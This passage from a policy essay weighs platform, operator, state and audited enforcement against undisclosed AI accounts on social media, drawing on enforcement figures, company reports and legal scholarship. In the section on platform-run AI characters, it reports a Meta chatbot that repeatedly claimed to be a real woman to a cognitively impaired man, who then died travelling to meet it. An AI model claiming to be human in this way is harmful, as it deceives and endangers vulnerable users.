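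The evidence of results is mostly official totals. In the first phase of a 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI, before the Measures took effect, the Cyberspace Administration reported action against more than 3,500 AI products and 3,700 accounts and the removal of about 960,000 items. It has since announced action against accounts that post unlabelled AI content. These totals have the same weakness as Facebook's removal counts. To find out whether the labels work, researchers would have to post known AI text on Chinese platforms and record how much of it is labelled.

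## Arguments for and against relying on platforms

Even in the EU and China, where disclosure law goes furthest, platforms do most of the daily work of finding undisclosed AI accounts. The dispute is mainly about whether the state should add nothing to that work, put a duty on operators, put a duty on platforms, or check how well platforms enforce such rules.

### The case for private enforcement

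A platform can act before an account does much harm. If account D, the football fan, logs in from a rented server, the platform already holds the login record and can suspend the account within seconds. A prosecutor would usually need a court order to see that record. The platform also doesn't need to know which country the operator is in, because it deletes an account run from Tel Aviv the same way as one run from Tehran.

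Platforms can also change their rules quickly. Reddit began applying its bot labels six days after announcing them, while California's AB 410 spent 21 months in the legislature and then lapsed.

Platforms also have less to prove. SB 1001 requires a prosecutor to show what the operator intended, while X only has to establish that software is clicking through its website. The lower standard is reasonable if suspension is a mild penalty and users can easily recover a wrongly suspended account. It is harder to defend if the user depends on the account for income and nobody answers the appeal.

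Some public officials also rely on informal requests to platforms. *Self-regulation and Discretion* (Suzor and Gillett, 2022) draws on interviews with 25 people, mainly in Australia, who try to influence what platforms remove. One regulator had never used its legal powers over social media companies in court. Instead, it asked for removals and publicly named companies that refused. An NGO employee said police often asked the NGO to pass on requests because platforms responded better to civil society. Only three interviewees came from government or intergovernmental bodies, so the study can't show how common this is.

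Suzor and Gillett conclude that platforms will always have discretion, whatever the law says, because somebody has to apply the rules to each case. Facebook acted against 1.1 billion fake accounts in one quarter. Courts couldn't hear even a thousandth of those cases, which would be 1.1 million hearings.

### The case against it

Voters can't remove the people who write Facebook's rules. Suzor reviewed the terms of service of 15 large English-language social media platforms in *The responsibilities of platforms* and found that all of them gave the owners broad, unfettered discretion. A company can therefore drop a rule as quickly as it can adopt one. X's users, for example, had no vote when the company began selling checkmarks.

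Enforcement can also depend on whom the complainant knows. One of Suzor and Gillett's interviewees, who worked on child abuse material for a public agency, said that even for clearly illegal content, success often depended on personal relationships between investigators and platform employees. Regulators got inconsistent responses when the content was less clearly unlawful. A hospital with no contact at the platform can't expect better treatment when it complains about an invented nurse.

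A platform can't force an operator to come forward. It can ask for a phone number or a face scan and close the account if nobody responds, but it can't search an office or freeze a bank account. The marketing firm behind the Dana account can abandon it and open a new one as "Maria, midwife" the next morning.

Strict enforcement on one site may also push operators to another. In the NATO researchers' test, purchased fake accounts survived far more often on TikTok than on X. An operator who could reach the same football supporters on either platform would have good reason to choose TikTok. Nobody appears to have measured how often operators of AI accounts switch platforms.

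Other companies can sometimes put pressure on a lax site. *The economics of platform liability* (Lefouili and Madio, 2022) gives the example of the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, which people had organised partly on the unmoderated sites Gab and Parler. After the attack, Google and Apple withdrew support for Parler in their app stores, and Amazon stopped hosting it. This was fast and effective, but it also meant that three companies decided whether a social network could operate.

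### Who gains from fake accounts

Radivojevic and colleagues suggested that platforms might be reluctant to remove bots because more accounts bring in more advertising revenue. They mentioned this only in passing and did not test it. Company reports give it some support.

Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to investors, warns that disabling accounts may reduce Meta's estimate of how many people use its products each day. In Reddit's *Q4 25 Earnings Call Transcript*, chief executive Huffman opens with annual revenue of $2.2 billion and more than 121 million daily users, up 19% in a year. Removing many fake accounts at once could make such user figures look worse, even if the site improved.

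Meta does tell investors about the problem, and estimated in late 2025 that less than 5% of the daily users it counts consisted solely of "violating" accounts, which include bots and spam. But this estimate can miss invented personas run by real people. Meta leaves a person out of it if it believes that they also have one active account that follows the rules. If the employee who runs Dana has an ordinary Facebook profile and Meta links the two, Dana adds nothing to the estimate. If Meta doesn't link them, it may count her as a second, genuine person.

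*Foundations for Platform Liability* by Spier and Van Loo (2025) explains how bad actors can be profitable for platforms. As users, they enlarge the audience that a platform sells to advertisers, and their provocative posts can keep other people on the site. As advertisers, they pay the platform directly.

The best evidence that platforms tolerate profitable bad actors concerns advertisers. In November 2025, Reuters reported on internal documents in which Meta projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. Meta called the 10% estimate rough and too inclusive. The documents don't show that Meta tolerates accounts like Dana's, which pay it nothing.

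Honest advertisers give platforms a reason to act against undisclosed AI accounts, because they want people, not bots, to see their ads. But they may find it hard to make a platform act. PPC Land describes a lawsuit in which LevelFields, an investment research firm, accused Reddit of failing to prevent click fraud. A judge dismissed the suit in December 2024, holding that Reddit's promise to use "reasonable means" to deliver ads according to the advertiser's criteria did not cover billing for fraudulent clicks. An advertiser with a contract like that can only advertise elsewhere. Reddit does have outside firms measure how well it filters out invalid ad traffic.

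Fake accounts also threaten the data that Reddit sells. AI companies pay for its posts because people wrote them, and Novaknown cites a reported $60 million a year from Google. But Reddit earns far less from data than from advertising. In the last quarter of 2025, it earned $690 million from ads and $36 million from other sources, mostly data licences, according to PPC Land. A 1% rise in ad revenue would therefore make up for a 19% fall in other revenue. Advertising's share was similar in the third quarter of 2026, at $847 million of Reddit's $895 million revenue, according to Novaknown.

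Reddit has a more direct reason to act against Dana. When she recommends a blood pressure monitor, its manufacturer gets publicity on Reddit without buying an ad there. That may be one reason Reddit's July 2026 detection system mainly targets stealth marketing. An account that argues about a war doesn't take business from Reddit in this way.

Platforms' product decisions also affect detection. After Reddit let users hide their posting history, moderators reported in January 2025 that bot farms were using the feature to conceal coordinated activity. Reddit's systems could still access the history, but volunteer moderators and other users could not. The feature also protects people from strangers who search their old posts, so it isn't evidence that Reddit wanted more bots.

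Lefouili and Madio's analysis helps explain which accounts a platform is likely to pursue. A platform has good reason to stop misconduct that drives users away. The incentive weakens if users can't easily leave, or if the harm falls on people who don't use the platform. The article also discusses ordinary products whose safety buyers can't observe. Without liability, a manufacturer gains nothing by making such a product safer.

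All three problems apply to undisclosed AI accounts. A reader who never discovers that Dana is invented has no reason to leave Instagram, and a reader who does find out may stay because her friends are there. If the football fan helps swing an election, the result also affects people who have never opened Facebook. Platforms that want profit should therefore remove visible spam and rigged votes, which contributed to Digg's closure, but they have much less reason to look for convincing personas.

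### When the platform runs the AI accounts

In September 2023, Meta introduced 28 AI characters, many with profiles on Facebook and Instagram. Some used celebrities' faces, and Meta withdrew those in less than a year. Others were entirely invented, including Liv, who presented herself as a Black queer mother of two.

The controversy began after a Meta executive told the Financial Times that the company expected AI characters to exist on its platforms much as ordinary accounts do. In January 2025, the existing profile of Liv, one of Meta's AI characters, attracted wide attention. Critics accused Meta of "digital blackface", and Meta deleted the remaining characters that month. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection dates Liv's release to January 2025, but its profile already existed by then.

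Liv's profile said that she was an AI managed by Meta, so she was not an undisclosed AI account. But she posted about a family she didn't have, and someone who saw only a picture in their feed could have missed the notice. Facebook's current rules forbid users to open a personal account for a fictional character, although Meta had run accounts for its own fictional characters on its platforms.

A notice may not be enough even in a private chat. In August 2025, Reuters reported on "Big sis Billie", a chatbot derived from one of the 2023 characters. The chat carried a notice that AI generated the messages, but the chatbot had repeatedly told a cognitively impaired man from New Jersey that it was a real woman and had given him an address in New York. He fell on his way there and later died. Reuters also reported that Meta's internal standards did not prohibit its chatbots from claiming to be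 real people.

Meta had started letting others make AI characters. In 2024, it announced that influencers would be able to create AI versions of themselves to talk to followers on Instagram, and promised clear and persistent disclosures. By late 2026, it was also offering its own agent, Muse. If Muse starts replying to comments, Meta will have to decide when its own product needs a label, and a strict rule could make that product less attractive.

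Private enforcement offers little protection here, because the company that writes the rule also operates the account. A legal duty on operators or providers would apply to Meta as well as to Dana's firm. Regulators would also find such cases easier than most, since Meta has a known address and can pay a fine.

### What the main theories predict

The legal scholar Kate Klonick sees platforms as private governors. In *The New Governors* (2018), she used interviews and internal documents to study Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, and found that they had developed detailed rules, trained people to apply them, and revised them under outside pressure. She attributes their moderation to American free-speech norms, a sense of corporate responsibility, and the need to provide the environment users expect.

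If this theory is right, platforms will act against AI accounts when users object to them. Reddit's labels and Meta's removal of Liv fit that prediction. Platforms would be less likely to act against accounts that users don't recognise as AI. Klonick is most concerned that people will lose a fair chance to take part and have no direct way to hold the platform accountable. The engineer who drafts with a chatbot, for example, could be suspended with no effective way to challenge the decision. Klonick would first ask platforms to improve their own systems, and would turn to regulation if that failed.

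Suzor puts more weight on the rule of law. In *Lawless*, he argues for "digital constitutionalism", in which companies that govern public life apply rules fairly and predictably, explain their decisions and offer independent review. His theory predicts that without such limits, similar cases will get different results. One reviewer might suspend the engineer and another might clear her, while Dana stays online because nobody complained. But Suzor warns that it would be disastrous to hold companies to exactly the same standards as states, which have armies, police and prisons. Requiring a full trial before every bot suspension would make enforcement impossible.

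Other scholars ask who can prevent harm most efficiently. Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986) defines gatekeeper liability as liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with wrongdoers. Accountants are a traditional example, and a platform could be another, because an undisclosed AI account needs the platform's service to reach readers.

The operator can usually prevent the harm most easily, by disclosing the AI. *Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) uses an economic model to show that platform liability is unnecessary if wrongdoers can pay in full for the harm they cause. If they can't, making the platform pay the remainder gives it a reason to detect and deter them. Spier and Van Loo extend the argument for platform liability to operators who are anonymous or beyond the reach of US law. On this reasoning, a law aimed at operators might be enough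 for Dana's firm, once someone identifies it. That law would not deter the football fan's foreign operator, so only a duty on the platform would make a difference.

The risk is that platforms would remove too many accounts. Suppose a platform has to pay L for each AI account it leaves online and loses v when it suspends a genuine user. If the chance that an account is AI is a, suspending it is cheaper when aL > (1 − a)v, which means:

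a > v / (v + L)

If a human user is worth $10 to a platform, and the platform must pay $90 for each undisclosed AI account it fails to remove, it will suspend any account with more than a 10% chance of being AI. Among accounts suspended right at that threshold, about nine in ten would belong to people. A law could reduce this problem by also penalising wrongful suspensions, or by making a platform liable only if it fails to take reasonable care. The second option would require regulators to define reasonable care for a detector whose error rates they can't see.

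Co-regulation is meant to combine private enforcement with public control. The think tank interface describes it as a strategy in which a government sets up a non-state system and negotiates the rules with those who must follow them, and often with consumer and civil-society groups. *The platform governance triangle* (Gorwa, 2019) maps such arrangements on a triangle of states, companies and non-governmental organisations.

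The EU's code on disinformation shows how an arrangement can move within that triangle. It began in 2018 as self-regulation, with signatories promising to close fake accounts and identify bots. The EU later tied it to the Digital Services Act, so that following the code could help a large platform show it was reducing risks. But joining remains voluntary, and Twitter left in 2023. Under the theory, platforms should report more and enforce more consistently if somebody can verify their claims. Without verification, co-regulation may lead them to write longer reports without improving enforcement.

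### The state's own weaknesses

A state that wants to punish the operator of the football fan account first needs the platform's records, which platforms don't always hand over quickly. Suzor and Gillett's interviewees said formal police requests were much slower than informal ones, partly because platforms had introduced stricter procedures after critics accused them of giving governments too much.

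Even a successful investigation may achieve nothing if the operator is abroad. US prosecutors charged Concord, a Russian company accused of funding the Internet Research Agency, but dropped the case in 2020. The government explained that the defendants had "no exposure to meaningful punishment in the event of a conviction" (quoted in Spier and Van Loo).

Legal action is also slow. The European Commission's decision on X's checkmark took nearly two years, and a network of agents can change its accounts many times in that time. Governments may also choose their targets for political reasons, as Vietnam did with its critics on Facebook.

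However, a state can do several things that no platform can. It can fine Dana's firm more than she earns, order it to repay customers, and make a payment company reveal who owns an account. It can also apply the same rule to every site, including those that would rather keep the traffic.

The number of court cases may understate what a law achieves. Suzor and Gillett point out that informal enforcement works partly because formal penalties are possible, so the regulator that never went to court may still have got results from its powers. SB 1001 can't have this effect on platforms because it gives them no duties. It could still deter operators, but only if they believe someone might find them.

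### Four ways to divide the work

The table compares four designs on the five tasks of a disclosure regime. In the last design, the law requires operators to disclose AI accounts, large platforms enforce that rule, and independent auditors test the results.

| Task | Platforms alone | Duty on operators | Duty on platforms | Law plus audited enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set a rule | Fast and detailed, but different on each site and easy to withdraw | The same for everyone, but slow to change | Common minimum, with a risk of excessive removal | Common minimum in law, with details that platforms can update |
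| Find accounts | Best data, but weak incentives against convincing personas | Depends on complaints and platform data | Stronger incentive to search, and probably more false accusations | Same data, with outside tests of missed accounts and mistakes |
| Identify operators | Limited to the platform's records unless it sues | Authorities can compel evidence, with little reach abroad | No improvement unless platforms must keep and share records | Platforms refer serious cases to authorities |
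| Impose penalties | Quick removal, but cheap replacement | Fines and repayment for operators within reach | Penalties fall on the platform, whoever ran the account | Removal for most accounts, fines for identifiable operators |
| Answer to the public | Only as much as the company allows | Open courts and elected legislators | Courts can review the duty, but most removals stay private | Published error rates and outside appeals, if auditors are independent |

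Leaving enforcement entirely to platforms works best for crude spam that annoys users and advertisers. The football fan's operator loses accounts but usually remains unknown. For Dana, the result depends on how much the platform cares about stealth marketing. Someone who is wrongly suspended has to rely on the platform's own appeal process.

Requiring operators to disclose AI accounts works well for identifiable businesses, including platforms that run their own AI characters. The requirement would cover Dana's firm only if its definition included invented personas whose output a person approves, which California's does not. Authorities would still need platforms to find most violations. Honest operators would probably comply first, so readers might wrongly assume that any account without a label belongs to a person.

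A legal duty to act against undisclosed AI accounts gives platforms a reason to look for accounts they would otherwise ignore. In the United States, the duty would have to be compatible with Section 230 and the First Amendment. It could also hurt small sites, since a hospital forum with 3,000 members can't afford Reddit's detection system. Lefouili and Madio warn that applying the same liability rules to every platform might strengthen the largest ones. But if small sites were exempt, people running undisclosed AI accounts could move to them.

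Under audited enforcement, platforms would still make the daily decisions, but outside auditors would also measure their performance. The auditors could open several hundred AI accounts and count how many the platform removes. If it removed half of 400 test accounts, the auditors would know its removal rate for accounts of that kind to within about five percentage points.

Measuring how often a detector wrongly flags real people takes much larger samples. To be 95% confident that it flags no more than one person in 10,000, auditors would need to test about 30,000 genuine accounts and find none wrongly flagged. They would need the platform's help to assemble such a sample and would have to be sure that the accounts belonged to real people.

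Platforms could also learn to recognise test accounts and remove those first, so auditors would have to keep changing their methods. Some tests should include invented personas run by a person. If a test used only automated accounts, platforms could do well on it while ignoring Dana. For ethical reasons, these personas couldn't befriend readers or give them medical advice, so they would be harder to detect than Dana.

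Under the Digital Services Act, a platform pays for its own audit, so an auditor who wants to keep the contract has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could instead choose the auditor and charge the platform a fee. That would reduce the platform's influence over the audit but increase the government's, so there would need to be limits on what the regulator could ask the auditor to look for.
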